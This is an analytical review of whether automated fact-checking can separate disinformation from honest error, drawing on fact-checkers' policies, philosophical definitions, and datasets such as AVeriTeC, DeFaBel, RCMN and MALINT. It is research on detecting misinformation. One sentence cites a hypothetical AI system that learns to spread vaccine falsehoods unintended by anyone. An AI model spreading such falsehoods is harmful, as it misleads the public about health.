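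Fact-checking organisations have written this difficulty into their policies. In *Why PolitiFact doesn't use the word 'lie'*, Holan (2018), then the site's editor, explained that a speaker may sincerely believe a false statement and that fact-checkers cannot be sure of a person's intention. She thought it fairly clear that Trump did not believe everything he said, since he often laughed at his own statements, but at other times he seemed completely convinced. PolitiFact (2025) still avoids the word "lie" because it implies "a degree of intent that we don't have the capacity to prove".

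PolitiFact's lowest rating, Pants on Fire, takes its name from a children's taunt about liars, but the site defines it as a rating for the most ridiculous falsehoods. A sincere believer in something absurd can therefore earn it. The annual "Lie of the Year", a name Holan once said was simply "a very catchy phrase", does not require proof of lying either. Its criteria are that a claim is repeated often, demonstrably false and consequential.

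Full Fact, a British charity, takes a similar approach. Its editor, Steve Nowottny, told a meeting of freelance journalists in 2022 that his team checks a claim's accuracy rather than the motive behind it and does not talk about people lying, according to London Freelance Branch's *Correcting the record*. One of his examples was Boris Johnson, who as prime minister repeatedly claimed that more people were in work than before the pandemic. The number of employees on payrolls had risen, but self-employment had fallen by more, so the total was down. Full Fact and two senior statistics officials wrote to him about it. Johnson eventually admitted to a committee of MPs that he had been using the figure incorrectly, but his admission does not show when he realised this.

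Journalists most often cite repetition after a correction as evidence of lying, but they disagree about its value. StopFake's *When is a false claim a lie?*, a reprint of an article from early 2017, describes the argument over whether Trump's claims of massive voter fraud were lies. The *New York Times* called them a lie, and its executive editor said the paper could discern intent because Trump had made the same claim before. Eugene Kiely, the director of FactCheck.org, replied that "the mere act of repetition isn't evidence of lying". He would want something like internal emails in which someone admits a claim is false and proposes to make it anyway. Glenn Kessler, the *Washington Post*'s fact-checker, said he could not get into someone's head and that Trump might be absolutely convinced the claim was true.

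By the end of 2018 Kessler had changed his approach and introduced a rating called the Bottomless Pinocchio. It was for claims that had earned three or four Pinocchios, the column's worst marks, and that a politician had repeated at least 20 times. After that many repetitions, according to the announcement quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, there could be "no question the politician is aware that his or her facts are wrong". In a video reported in TheWrap's *Washington Post Fact Checker Introduces Whole New Category for Trump Era*, he said that such a claim "basically becomes disinformation".

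Kiely's "isn't evidence" seems too strong. People who know that a claim is false and don't care are probably more likely to keep repeating it than people who would rather be right, so repetition should somewhat raise the odds that a speaker is in the first group. Kessler's inference is also too quick, because twenty repetitions make it very likely that a politician has heard the correction but don't show that he accepted it. Kessler's remark from 2017 describes a man who would reject any evidence put to him. In any case, the Bottomless Pinocchio depends on a count of what one person has said over months, which a system that receives only c and E doesn't have.

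Researchers who want to separate lies from other falsehoods therefore have to do it themselves. British and Spanish fact-checkers had identified falsehoods by party leaders, which Lilleker and Perez-Escolar (2023) then sorted into misinformation, "alternative facts", bullshit and lies. The two researchers examined 466 statements, according to Bournemouth University.

### How the claimant came to make the claim

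Human fact-checkers often need to know why someone made a claim before they can refute it, so in practice the questions of intent and truth, and the evidence for each, are less separate than they have seemed so far.

Glockner and colleagues give the example of a false claim that making COVID-19 vaccines might mean killing 500,000 sharks. No document states that vaccine production will leave sharks unharmed, because nobody had reason to write one. PolitiFact refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil harvested from sharks. The facts about squalene contradict the claim only for someone who knows that it depends on this assumption.

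The source guarantee is an assurance that the evidence is, or refers to, the claimant's own reason for making the claim. Global counter-evidence refutes a claim without this guarantee. For example, a transcript of Ron DeSantis answering a question about coronavirus refutes the claim that nobody ever asked him about it, whatever the claimant's reason was.

To find out how often each kind of refutation occurs, researchers studied 100 false or mostly false claims, half from PolitiFact and half from Snopes. They set aside 25 that involved material such as manipulated images or scam websites. Fact-checkers had refuted 49 of the remaining 75 (65.3%) by relying on the source guarantee. In 35 of these, they showed that the claimant had reasoned badly or misread a source, as when people mistook a tax proposal for a plan to spy on bank accounts. In the other 14, they traced the claim to an untrustworthy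 source, such as the satirical article behind a story that a terrorist in Barcelona was Barack Obama's cousin. They refuted only 20 claims (26.7%) with global counter-evidence. For five more, they found no trustworthy support, and for the last they relied on experts.

The exact shares are uncertain because the sample is small and one article can contain several strategies. In a pilot, two of the researchers agreed on the main strategy for nine claims out of ten. Still, a fair number of disagreements would not close the gap between 49 and 20.

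The page about squalene does not mention killing sharks for vaccines, so a system that searches using only the words of the claim has no basis for linking the two. To find the page that explains the mistake, it would already need to have identified the claim as a mistake about squalene. Glockner and colleagues see two solutions: finding global counter-evidence, or learning the claimant's source from something other than the claim's content, such as the post it came from. Systems that search the live web can attempt the second if they are given the original post and not just a cleaned-up version of the claim.

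Fact-checkers ask claimants for their sources. Full Fact's *How we fact check* describes this as a normal step unless the source is obvious, and the charity does so whoever made the claim. In Ashby, the clerk would produce the notice about early-voting sites and probably be embarrassed. The neighbour would mention a post she had seen. The operator, if he replied at all, might also produce the notice, having chosen it as a cover story. The claimant's source is therefore useful evidence about intent, though people can fake it. Rewriting a post as a self-contained claim usually removes the source, which makes the claim harder to refute and leaves less evidence of whether the author was honest.

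### What speaker and publisher details can add

Some systems also use details about the speaker and the medium. Thorne and Vlachos treat these details as a prior, meaning that the details shift the starting probability that a claim is true but are not evidence about the claim itself.

Adding these details, m, makes the output V(c, E, m), which can differ between the clerk and the operator. But if the output is still "true" or "false", any difference is a mistake, because the polls in Ashby close at 8 p.m. no matter who posts about them. A system that uses m to infer intent has to make a separate prediction about the poster, which needs its own training labels. A record of past falsehoods is also ambiguous, because it could belong to a habitual liar or to someone who believes whatever he reads.

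Details about the publisher are also weak evidence of intent because they apply to everything it publishes. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that catalogues pro-Kremlin messages, warns in its database that listing a case does not necessarily mean that the outlet has links to the Kremlin or "has intentionally sought to disinform". If even this project does not infer intent from the publisher and the message together, a classifier trained on lists of suspect outlets should not do so either.

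### Are fact-checkers' labels a proxy for intent?

Baissa, Fuoli and Grieve (2025), linguists who compare the language of fake and real news, take nearly the opposite view. In *Veracity and register in fake news analysis*, they argue that fact-checkers' labels are better read as a proxy for the author's communicative intent than as a measure of truth.

There are two main arguments that a fact-checking verdict carries little information about intent. The first is that fact-checkers mostly compare an article with mainstream sources, so a label of "false" shows that the article departs from the consensus of the time, which can be wrong. For example, before the 2003 war, major news organisations endorsed the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The second is that someone who makes an honest mistake writes much as they would if they had the facts right, so falsehood alone should not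 affect the language. On the second argument, if fake and real news do differ systematically in style, only the writers' intent can explain it.

*The Language of Fake News* (Grieve and Woodfield, 2023) compares genuine and fabricated articles by Jayson Blair, a *New York Times* reporter who invented stories. It found that the genuine articles packed in more information and showed more conviction. The comparison is unusually clean because Blair wrote both sets. It also did not depend on fact-checkers' labels to establish deceit. According to the book's introduction, Blair admitted to falsifying stories, and an inquiry by the newspaper identified which ones.

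Baissa and colleagues disagree with this section's argument less than it first appears, because by intent they mean an intent to challenge mainstream views, not an intent to deceive. They accept that some writers of fake news sincerely believe it and regard their work as activism, and that an intent to deceive is often impossible to verify. Even if the labels were a perfect proxy for an intent to challenge mainstream views, a "false" rating would not separate disinformation from honest error.

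The labels are also a doubtful proxy for an intent to challenge accepted views. The clerk in Ashby was not challenging anything, yet his post is as false as the operator's. The idea is more plausible for the 137 news-style articles on climate change, vaccination and COVID-19 that Baissa and colleagues collected, which fact-checkers had rated mostly false or worse. Anyone who writes 800 words against vaccination probably knows that the medical establishment disagrees. But their paper proposes this reading without testing it against a separate measure of the writers' intent. The 548 real articles in the comparison come from mainstream outlets and established blogs, so the design partly builds in a contrast between mainstream and fringe.

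Differences in style may also have causes other than intent. Baissa and colleagues warn that many datasets compare newspapers with blogs or partisan Facebook pages, which differ in style whether or not they are accurate. To reduce this problem, they matched their articles by topic and type of publication. Subject matter can also mislead a classifier. Thibault and colleagues found that in one dataset of tweets, nearly all those mentioning politicians had the label "false", so a program trained on it could score well by detecting politicians' names.

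Suppose the labels do correlate with intent to deceive, and 70% of the articles rated false are deliberately deceptive while the other 30% are honest mistakes. A linguist could still use the labels to study how deceptive writing differs in style. If deliberate articles differ from honest ones by δ on some measure of style, the articles rated false will differ from honest ones by 0.7δ on average, and a large enough sample will show the difference. But someone who uses the label to decide whether a particular author meant to deceive has a 30% chance of accusing that author wrongly, and collecting more articles does not reduce that chance.

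Analysing writing style instead of the labels would reveal more about the intent of an article's author than about the intent of the people who share it. If the neighbour pastes the operator's post word for word, she copies his style along with his claim, so even a program that detected deceptive writing perfectly would flag both posts.

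## How deception and falsehood come apart

In the Ashby example so far, everyone has posted the same false sentence, but the operator could also mislead voters with a true one. On the morning of the election he could write, "Ashby's early-voting sites close at 6 p.m." The election office's page on early voting confirms this, but many people who see the post that day will think they have to vote by 6. A fact-verification system that found the page would label the claim "supported".

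Philosophers have used cases like this to test definitions of disinformation. In *What Is Disinformation?*, Fallis (2015) examines more than a dozen kinds and finds that every earlier definition gets some of them wrong.

### True or false, meant to mislead or not

The familiar kind of disinformation is both false and meant to mislead. During the 2004 American presidential campaign, a photograph circulated that seemed to show John Kerry sharing a stage with Jane Fonda at a rally against the Vietnam War. Someone had combined pictures from two different events.

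Falsehoods that nobody meant to deceive with are more varied. When the *Chicago Tribune* ran the headline "Dewey Defeats Truman" in 1948, its editors believed that Thomas Dewey had been elected president, and many readers probably did too. Satire differs because its authors know it is false. The *Onion*, a satirical newspaper, once made up a poll in which 77% of rural white voters preferred spending time with Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, to spending time with Barack Obama. Iran's state news agency reported it as fact. Some people sincerely believe that the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and say so in public. They don't mean to mislead anyone, but Fallis points out that some websites and media outlets gain readers and viewers by promoting their claims.

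Fallis also describes true statements intended to mislead. Men hunting Saint Athanasius met him and asked him where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away," and they did not realise who he was. More recently, a television commercial showed Black Flag Roach Killer beating a rival product. Nothing on screen was literally false, but the advertiser had used roaches bred to resist the rival's poison.

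True statements made without intent to deceive are mostly harmless, but they can still mislead. Søe (2018), in *Algorithmic detection of misinformation and disinformation*, calls it "true misinformation" when someone passes on a misleading truth without noticing that it misleads. If the neighbour in Ashby reshares the post about early voting to help her friends, the post is accurate and she means well, but her friends may still miss the vote.

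| | Meant to mislead | Not meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **False** | The Kerry and Fonda photograph | "Dewey Defeats Truman"; satire taken seriously; conspiracy theories spread by believers |
| **True** | Athanasius's answer; the roach commercial | Ordinary accurate statements; a misleading truth passed on in good faith |

At best, a fact-verification system can tell whether a claim is true or false (the rows of this table), but disinformation differs from honest error in whether the speaker intends to deceive (the columns).

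A liar can also tell the truth by accident. Suppose the police ask where your friend is hiding. You think he is with his cousins, so you say he is in the cemetery, but he has in fact gone there. You have lied, but the police have learned the truth. Fallis does not count this as disinformation, because what you said was not misleading. Athanasius's answer was also true and meant to deceive, but he knew it was true and chose it for the false impression it would give.

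### Falsehood, intention and function

The simplest definition in Fallis's survey comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wrote in 2005 that false content is disinformation if its source knows it is false. Jokes and sarcasm are a problem for this definition, because the speaker knows they are false and expects the audience to know it too. Road maps are also a problem, because cartographers knowingly draw roads wider than their true scale so that they are visible.

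Floridi's 2011 version requires that the source convey the false content in order to mislead. This correctly excludes jokes and maps but still wrongly excludes Athanasius and the roach commercial. Floridi replied to such criticism that a company buying rails for a line between two cities needs to know the distance in metres, and that Fallis was worrying about centimetres. Fallis answers that misleading truths are common, perhaps even more common than deceptive falsehoods. People disapprove of misleading less than of lying, and intent to deceive is harder to prove when someone has said nothing false, so deceivers have a reason to stick to the truth when they can. Fallis's answer seems right for fact verification, because the operator in Ashby can escape a "refuted" verdict just by rewording his post.

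Without the requirement of falsehood, disinformation can be defined as misleading content that its source intends to be misleading. This is close to the working definition used so far. An earlier version of Fallis's account was too broad because it also included content that the source merely *foresees* will mislead. It would count stories in the *Onion* as disinformation, since the editors know that a few readers will believe them.

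Fallis also gave up the requirement of intention because of sincere conspiracy theorists, who neither intend nor foresee that they will mislead anyone. He still thinks it is no accident that people are misled, since outlets that promote the claims gain an audience that finds them convincing, which keeps the claims in circulation. His final definition of disinformation is "misleading information that has the function of misleading someone".

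Things can get a function by design, as a chair does, or by evolution, as a heart does. Similarly, a lie has the function of misleading people because the liar intends it to, while a conspiracy theory can have that function because someone benefits when it misleads people. The *Onion* also gains readers by printing falsehoods, but Fallis notes that they come because they find the stories funny.

On this account, whether something is disinformation depends on its history. Fallis compares this to being a Van Gogh painting, since even an exact copy of one is not a Van Gogh. Something can also become disinformation after it is published. An *Onion* story would do so if the editors seriously defended it as accurate. Sometimes silence might be enough, because if a source sees that people have been misled and could correct them but does not, it is no longer an accident that they are misled. So if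 someone shows the clerk in Ashby the right closing time and he leaves his post up, his honest error could become disinformation even though the post is unchanged.

Harris (2023), in *Beyond Belief*, is not persuaded by the example of the sincere believers. He suggests that people call conspiracy theories disinformation because someone often does use them to manipulate an audience. When nobody intends to manipulate anyone, he sees no clear reason to call them more than misinformation. Harris's position is more useful for separating disinformation from honest error, because under Fallis's definition a sincere believer's post can be both. It seems better to say that the believer made an honest error and to ask separately what the outlet that published the post knew and wanted.

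Harris's other objection applies equally to the working definition and to Fallis's. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, media close to the Kremlin blamed Ukrainian fighter jets in one story and a NATO attempt on Vladimir Putin's plane in another. Anyone who wanted the public to believe one of these stories had no reason to spread the other. Drawing on observers of Russian propaganda, Harris thinks the aim was to confuse people so that they would give up on finding out what had happened.

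Fallis considered a similar case, in which the Allies sent fake radio messages before D-Day to suggest that they would invade at Calais. Even if the Germans didn't believe the messages, the radio traffic could still have kept them from working out that the Allies would land in Normandy. He allows that his definition might need to cover content that prevents true beliefs. The working definition needs the same small extension, because an operator who floods Ashby with five different closing times is spreading disinformation even if nobody believes any of them.

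### Disinformation as a cause of ignorance

The philosopher Mona Simion, whose work Harris discusses, proposed a more radical definition in 2023. She rejects the common assumptions that disinformation is a kind of information or misinformation and that it must have the intention or function of misleading people. She counts content as disinformation in a given context if, under normal conditions, it tends to create or increase ignorance in that context.

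Simion's main example is a trusted village journalist who gives far too much weight to any scientific disagreement. The journalist reports on local television that scientists disagree about climate change and the safety of vaccines, which is true, though very few scientists dissent. Viewers then hesitate to believe experts. The journalist has said nothing false and did not mean to mislead anyone, but Simion considers this a classic case of disinformation. Another of her examples is an AI system that learns to spread falsehoods about vaccines although nobody intended it to. Harris doubts that this is disinformation.

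Simion also gives a more precise version. For an audience A and a true proposition p, a message r carries disinformation about p if

P(p | r) < P(p)

where P is the probability of p on the evidence available to A. Let p be "polling stations in Ashby are open at 7 p.m. today", and suppose that a resident's evidence makes this 95% likely. If the post about early-voting sites brings it down to 60%, the post carries disinformation for her. She does not have to end up with a false belief, or with any belief about the matter at all. A flood of contradictory closing times could lower the probability in the same way, so the account handles the stories about Flight 17 without any extension.

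The formula also covers a lot of ordinary conversation. Suppose I tell you truthfully that it is raining, and you know that Mary dislikes rain. Given your evidence, my remark makes it less likely that Mary is out for a walk. If she is out walking, then by this formula I have disinformed you about it. Simion accepts that people can disinform others blamelessly. She says the accusation would sound absurd because nobody was talking about Mary's walk.

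That reply is consistent, but Simion's definition does not separate disinformation from honest error. The clerk, the operator and the neighbour all make it less likely, on their readers' evidence, that the polls are open at 7 p.m., so under this definition all three have spread disinformation. The definition is useful for judging how much a message damages public knowledge, but someone deciding whether to accuse the clerk of deceit needs a narrower one.

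### What a detector would have to observe

Søe compared four automatic detection projects from the 2010s and found that they used four different definitions of misinformation and three of disinformation, so different systems could label the same tweet differently. The projects focused mainly on whether content was true or false. Søe argues that a detector should first check whether content is misleading, then whether that was intentional, and only then whether it is true.

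The argument relies on a distinction made by Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, between what a sentence means and what a speaker means by it. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for Mr X, a student applying for a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that Mr X's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. Readers will gather that Mr X is no good at philosophy, since the teacher would otherwise have mentioned his ability. Grice called a message conveyed this way an implicature.

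In Grice's version of the reference letter, the implicature that Mr X is bad at philosophy is true. Søe adds a version in which Mr X is good at philosophy and the teacher wants to hide it. The letter is the same, and every word of it is still true, but now it is disinformation. To distinguish the two versions, one would have to know how good Mr X is at philosophy, which the letter does not mention, and what the teacher intended. Irony, by contrast, uses false words to convey something true. A detector that relies on literal truth would therefore miss the malicious letter and wrongly flag an ironic remark.

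One could object that the malicious reference still has a false implicature, so checking for falsehood is enough if the detector also checks what a text implies. Søe replies that people can also mislead by omission, in which case the only falsehood may be the belief that the reader forms. This answers the objection only in part, because someone could write down that belief, for example "I have to vote by 6", and check it like any other claim. But they would first have to predict that readers will form it, and a verdict on the original sentence does not help with that.

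The definitions differ in what they would require a detector to find out:

| Disinformation is … | A case that causes trouble | What a detector would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| false content whose source knows it is false | Jokes; Athanasius's answer | Whether the content is false; what the source believed |
| false content meant to mislead | Athanasius's answer | Whether the content is false; what the source wanted |
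| misleading content meant to be misleading | Believers whose claims bring outlets readers | What readers will conclude; what the source wanted |
| misleading content with the function of misleading (Fallis) | Contradictory stories meant to confuse | What readers will conclude; what the source wanted, or who gains from misleading them |
| content that tends to create ignorance (Simion) | The true remark about rain | What the audience's evidence supports before and after the message |

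Fact verification directly provides only one of these observations, whether the content is false, and only the first two definitions require it. A practical advantage of Fallis's definition is that it may be easier to find out who gains from a claim than what its author was thinking. For example, an outlet's advertising income leaves records, but the investigator would still have to show that the income came from misleading people and not from amusing or informing them.

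Readers can draw different conclusions from the same message. In Fallis's example, a letter forged by Professor Moriarty fools Dr Watson but not Sherlock Holmes, so it is misleading only to Watson. One solution is to ask what a reasonable person would conclude, as American regulators do for advertising. Another is to count how many people are misled. Fallis cites a finding that American courts usually treat an advertisement as deceptive if it conveys a false claim to at least 15% of its target audience. Someone could test the early-voting post by showing it to a few hundred voters on election day and asking them when the polls close. This would measure how misleading the post is without any guess about the operator's motives.

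### Why a logically sound verdict does not help

Some researchers want fact-verification systems to prove their verdicts. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works related to this aim, many of them on methods such as automated theorem proving, whose results a second program can check. They propose that a system's evidence should logically entail the justification it gives. This rule would address a real weakness of current systems by catching explanations that sound reasonable but do not follow from the documents, though it would not catch the operator's true post.

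Write E ⊨ c for "the evidence E entails the claim c". Here c is the claim that Ashby's early-voting sites close at 6 p.m., and E is the election office's page on early voting. E entails c, and the proof is as short as a proof can be. Now let o be the fact that the operator left out, that ordinary polling stations close at 8. In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so

if E ⊨ c, then E ∪ {o} ⊨ c

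The system can retrieve the missing fact o and still has to return "supported" for the claim c. The mistaken belief b, "I have to vote by 6", does not appear in the proof. If the system were given b as a second claim, it could easily prove that o contradicts it. But it cannot derive by logic alone that people who read c are likely to believe b, because that is a fact about readers.

Wording the claim more carefully would help in some cases. Kekatos and colleagues find that automated systems largely skip specifying which period, population and measure a claim refers to. Existing tools may replace "we" with the name of a country but do not settle the other details. When a politician picks the starting year that makes a trend look best, stating the year in the claim at least makes the choice visible. Someone still has to judge whether another year would have shown a different trend, and whether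 readers would care.

### Labels for selective truth

AVeriTeC's fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", partly addresses this problem, but it groups selective truths with claims on which sources disagree. Schlichtkrull and colleagues explain that sources may legitimately interpret the same event differently.

Using one label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking is convenient for annotators, but it mixes very different situations. If two reliable sources give different figures for a country's unemployment, a politician who quotes one of them may be honest. A politician who knows that unemployment rose for three years and mentions only the month in which it fell probably isn't. The label also doesn't show whether an omission was deliberate, since someone can leave out context because they don't know it.

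The label applies to 63 of the 1,000 test claims (6.3%). Some of those involve conflicting sources instead of cherry-picking, so the share of cherry-picked claims must be smaller, though annotators may also have missed some misleading omissions and labelled those claims "supported". The figure describes claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, not what people say in general.

The AVeriTeC baseline had an F1 score of 0.15 on this label with human-selected evidence, compared with 0.74 for "refuted". With evidence it found itself, it scored 0.10, and an early ChatGPT model scored 0.02. The baseline's rule of looking for evidence on both sides suits conflicting sources, but the evidence about a cherry-picked claim can all be on one side. In the Ashby example, the page on early voting supports the claim, and the notice about ordinary polling stations does not address it.

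### Arguments that their writers did not believe

AVeriTeC has no information about what speakers believed. Velutharambath and colleagues collected this information for DeFaBel, a set of 1,031 short arguments in German by 164 people. They chose 30 statements on which people's beliefs differ, 12 of them true and 18 false, and asked participants to argue for them. One instruction was "Convince me that eating watermelon seeds will cause indigestion." Participants said whether they believed each statement, on a five-point scale, only after writing all their arguments. An argument counts as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement.

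All four combinations of truth and sincerity were common. Of the 655 arguments for false statements, 426 (65%) were deceptive and 229 were sincere. Of the 376 arguments for true statements, 217 (58%) were deceptive and 159 were sincere. A perfect fact-verification system would have refuted the statements behind 229 sincere texts and supported the statements behind 217 deceptive ones. Learning that a statement was false would have multiplied the odds of deception by only about 1.12.

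We can't assume that number holds in ordinary life, because Velutharambath and colleagues chose which statements people argued for, deliberately picking ones that divide opinion. When people choose their own topics, most of their lies may be factually false, which would make the ratio higher. DeFaBel does show that researchers can collect texts in which truth and sincerity are nearly independent. They need such texts to find out whether a program has learned to recognise lies or just common misconceptions.

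The labels also simplify what deception is. Participants who chose the midpoint of the scale count as deceptive, although someone undecided about watermelon seeds is hardly lying. All participants were following instructions and had been promised a bonus for convincing arguments, so they had less at stake than a real deceiver would.

The 217 deceptive arguments for true statements also differ from Athanasius's case. One participant did not believe that camels store fat in their humps but wrote a persuasive paragraph saying that they do. The claim was true by accident, as in the cemetery example, so a reader who trusted the paragraph would have learned something true. DeFaBel therefore contains many insincere texts about true statements, but it was not designed to collect misleading truths.

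### How texts mislead, and whether models can tell

*RCMN* (Yi, 2026), short for "reader-centric misleadingness understanding", presents a dataset of 2,216 public messages from 2019 to 2025. All had been examined by fact-checkers, mostly American organisations such as PolitiFact and FactCheck.org. For each message, the dataset records the conclusion readers will probably draw and the conclusion the evidence justifies. The further apart the two are, the more misleading the message is, whether or not its individual statements are true.

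Yi illustrates the idea with a post about Donald Trump and Joe Biden that gives accurate figures for changes in an official measure of poverty. A system that checked the figures would find no error, but readers will probably conclude that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's increased it. The figures do not justify that conclusion, because the pandemic and temporary relief programmes affected them, and the post says little about either.

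The dataset also records the main way each message misleads. Among the 2,052 messages with this label, unsupported inference is the most common at 24.8%, followed by exaggeration or distorted numbers at 22.8% and omission or selective presentation at 17.6%. Fabrication or alteration accounts for only 16.1%, authentic material in the wrong context for 11.2%, and misattribution for 7.5%.

Yi correctly concludes that checking facts is not enough to find misleading content, but this does not mean that 84% of misleading messages are true. An exaggerated number or a misattributed quotation is false even if nobody fabricated a document. Unsupported inference and omission are the mechanisms most likely to mislead with accurate statements. Together they make up 42% of the messages, and some of those will also contain false statements.

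Yi gave five AI models each claim along with its speaker, date and setting, but not the evidence. The models were very good at predicting what readers would conclude. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a conclusion fully equivalent to the dataset's in 97% of cases, and the weakest model, the small Qwen3-VL-8B, did so in 84%. In 2018 Søe, relying partly on a paper from 1992, doubted that algorithms could work out implicatures at all. These results suggest that current models can work out many of them, at least when they know the setting of a message.

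The models had more trouble identifying *how* a message misleads. Claude Fable 5 did best, with an average F1 of 0.520 across the categories, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.383. Both scored lower on omission, at 0.463 and 0.276, as one would expect, because a model without the evidence has to guess what the author left out. The test does not show how well they would do if they could search for the missing facts.

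The models were also poor at recognising messages that were not misleading. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.393 and the others between 0.031 and 0.184. The dataset has only 63 such messages because it consists of messages that fact-checkers had found worth investigating. Labelling every message as misleading would therefore do little harm to a model's results here, but on an ordinary social media feed it would wrongly flag many people's posts.

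The labels are partly circular. GPT-5.6 Sol helped prepare the evidence used to make them, and a model drafted each label before human annotators checked it. The "likely reader interpretation" is therefore a judgment by a model and its reviewers about what readers would think, and nobody checked it with a sample of readers. The 97% agreement could partly reflect similarities in how AI models predict readers' interpretations.

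RCMN labels 63.4% of its messages as having "distortive" intent, and none of the non-misleading ones. Yi suggests that distortive intent may be a strong sign that a message is misleading. But the dataset defines distortive communication as steering readers towards a conclusion that the evidence does not justify, which is nearly the same as its definition of misleading. A message from someone who sincerely believes a conspiracy theory could easily get this label. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an F1 of 0.959 on distortive intent and Claude Fable 5 reached 0.824, though GPT-5.6 Sol helped prepare the dataset, which may explain some of its lead. Neither score is evidence that a model can tell what an author meant to do, and neither applies to classifiers trained for that purpose.

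### Accurate stories that discouraged vaccination

How much harm do misleading truths do compared with falsehoods? The best estimate concerns COVID-19 vaccines. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, studied 13,206 vaccine-related links that people in the United States saw on the platform. They combined experiments on 18,725 participants with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning. Their measure of a link's impact is, roughly,

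impact = number of people who saw it × its effect on a person who sees it

The researchers could not test every link. They measured how 130 headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated and extrapolated to the rest, according to CIDRAP's news report *Study*. VaccineNation's summary, *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation*, reports that the best predictor of a harmful effect was how strongly a story implied that vaccines endanger health.

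Fact-checkers working with Facebook had flagged some of the links as false, out of context or a mixture of true and false. Seeing one of these links made a person more reluctant to get vaccinated than seeing a typical unflagged story that cast doubt on vaccines. But VaccineNation reports that the flagged links received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* quotes the researchers as saying that unflagged content that encouraged scepticism had 46 times the total impact of flagged misinformation. *Jenny Allen Vaccine Misinformation* (Scheffler, 2024) estimates the resulting drop in vaccination intentions at 2.3 percentage points and the number of people who went unvaccinated because of it at very roughly 3 million. Dividing 2.3 by 46 gives a drop of about 0.05 percentage points for the flagged links.

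These estimates could be wrong for several reasons. People do not always do what they say they intend to, and a headline in an experiment may affect them differently from one in a busy feed. Extrapolating from 130 headlines to 13,206 links adds uncertainty. Some unflagged links must also have contained falsehoods, since fact-checkers never looked at most of the links. Still, the gap in exposure is so large that the main result would hold even if the estimated effects were considerably off.

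The *Chicago Tribune* reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccination and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating. More than 50 million Facebook users saw the story, over a fifth of the platform's American users, and it had more than six times as many views as all the flagged content combined, according to CIDRAP. The flagged links would have had to be more than six times as persuasive per view to match the article's impact.

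The story was accurate, so a fact-verification system should label its claims "supported". Whether it was disinformation depends on the definition. Nothing in these accounts of the research suggests that the editors meant to mislead anyone, so it was not disinformation under the working definition. Under Fallis's definition, the answer depends on whether the newspaper gained readers because the story misled them or simply because an unexplained death is news. Under Simion's definition, it probably was disinformation for many readers, because it made the true claim that the vaccines were safe for nearly everyone seem less likely.

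## Attempts to predict intent from texts and posting histories

Because a fact-check verdict carries little information about intent, some researchers have tried to predict intent directly. Most start from the text of an article, while others look at what a person posted earlier and what other people were posting at the time. Both approaches need examples whose intent is already known, and these are hard to get.

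### News articles labelled for malicious intent

MALINT is a set of 1,600 English news articles from about 50 sources. According to *MALICious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, it is the first English dataset in which people labelled both disinformation and the malicious intent behind it. Annotators trained by fact-checkers first labelled each article as credible or as disinformation, and judged 584 (36.5%) to be disinformation. For each of those, they then marked which, if any, of five intents applied, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views.

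Two people labelled each article independently. They agreed on credibility in 85% of cases but on intent in only 65%. A supervisor then made a third pass with both sets of labels in view and settled disagreements by discussion, which raised agreement above 95%. This shows that the annotators could reach a consensus, but it is weaker evidence that they judged intent correctly.

The team tested 12 language models on each intent separately. It also tested a simple statistical program that only counts the words in an article.

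| Intent | Articles | Best model's F1 | Word counts' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining public institutions | 321 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Undermining international organisations and alliances | 234 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Promoting social stereotypes or antagonisms | 222 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Changing political views | 197 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Promoting anti-scientific views | 154 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Higher scores are probably possible now. The large language models tested were mostly small or cheap ones from 2024 and early 2025, and the other models read only the first 256 tokens of each article, perhaps a fifth of the average length.

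Classifiers based on word counts perform surprisingly close to the best models, which suggests that the labels depend a good deal on subject matter. The team's definition of malicious intent also suggests this, because it describes such intent as a generalisation of a disinformation narrative, meaning a pattern that recurs across many misleading articles. A model can learn to recognise a familiar story about vaccines or NATO without learning anything about the person repeating it.

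### Asking about intent to find disinformation

The team also used the five intents to help models detect disinformation, with a method it calls intent-based inoculation. The name comes from a theory in psychology that people resist persuasion better if someone first warns them about it and gives them counterarguments.

The method uses two prompts. In the first, the model M receives the text T, descriptions K of the five intents and instructions G₁. It answers yes or no for each intent and gives its reasons, which produces an analysis A:

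A = M(T, K, G₁)

In the second, the model receives the text again, a warning θ that it may hide malicious intent, the analysis and new instructions G₂. It then decides whether the text is disinformation:

y = M(T, θ, A, G₂)

For an article claiming that a government uses vaccines to control its population, the model might first answer "yes" for both undermining public institutions and promoting anti-scientific views. Its input would then include both answers when it chose between "disinformation" and "credible".

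Across five models, three prompt styles and five English datasets, the average F1 rose from 0.716 to 0.778, a relative gain of 9%. The method helped more with articles (0.731 to 0.805) than with short social media posts (0.686 to 0.720). F1 also rose from 0.789 to 0.849 on texts published after the models' training data ended, so the gain does not depend on the models having seen the texts before. In six other languages, the average relative gain was about 20%.

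These are good results for detecting disinformation, but judging articles more accurately does not show that the model correctly describes what their authors wanted. The gain may simply come from examples of common false stories, such as NATO dragging peaceful countries into war. The descriptions given to the model included these examples, but the ordinary prompts used for comparison did not. Telling a model which stories to look for could help even without any mention of intent. The large gains in other languages fit this explanation, because the disinformation in those tests was pro-Kremlin material, which often uses such stories.

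### A dataset without honest errors

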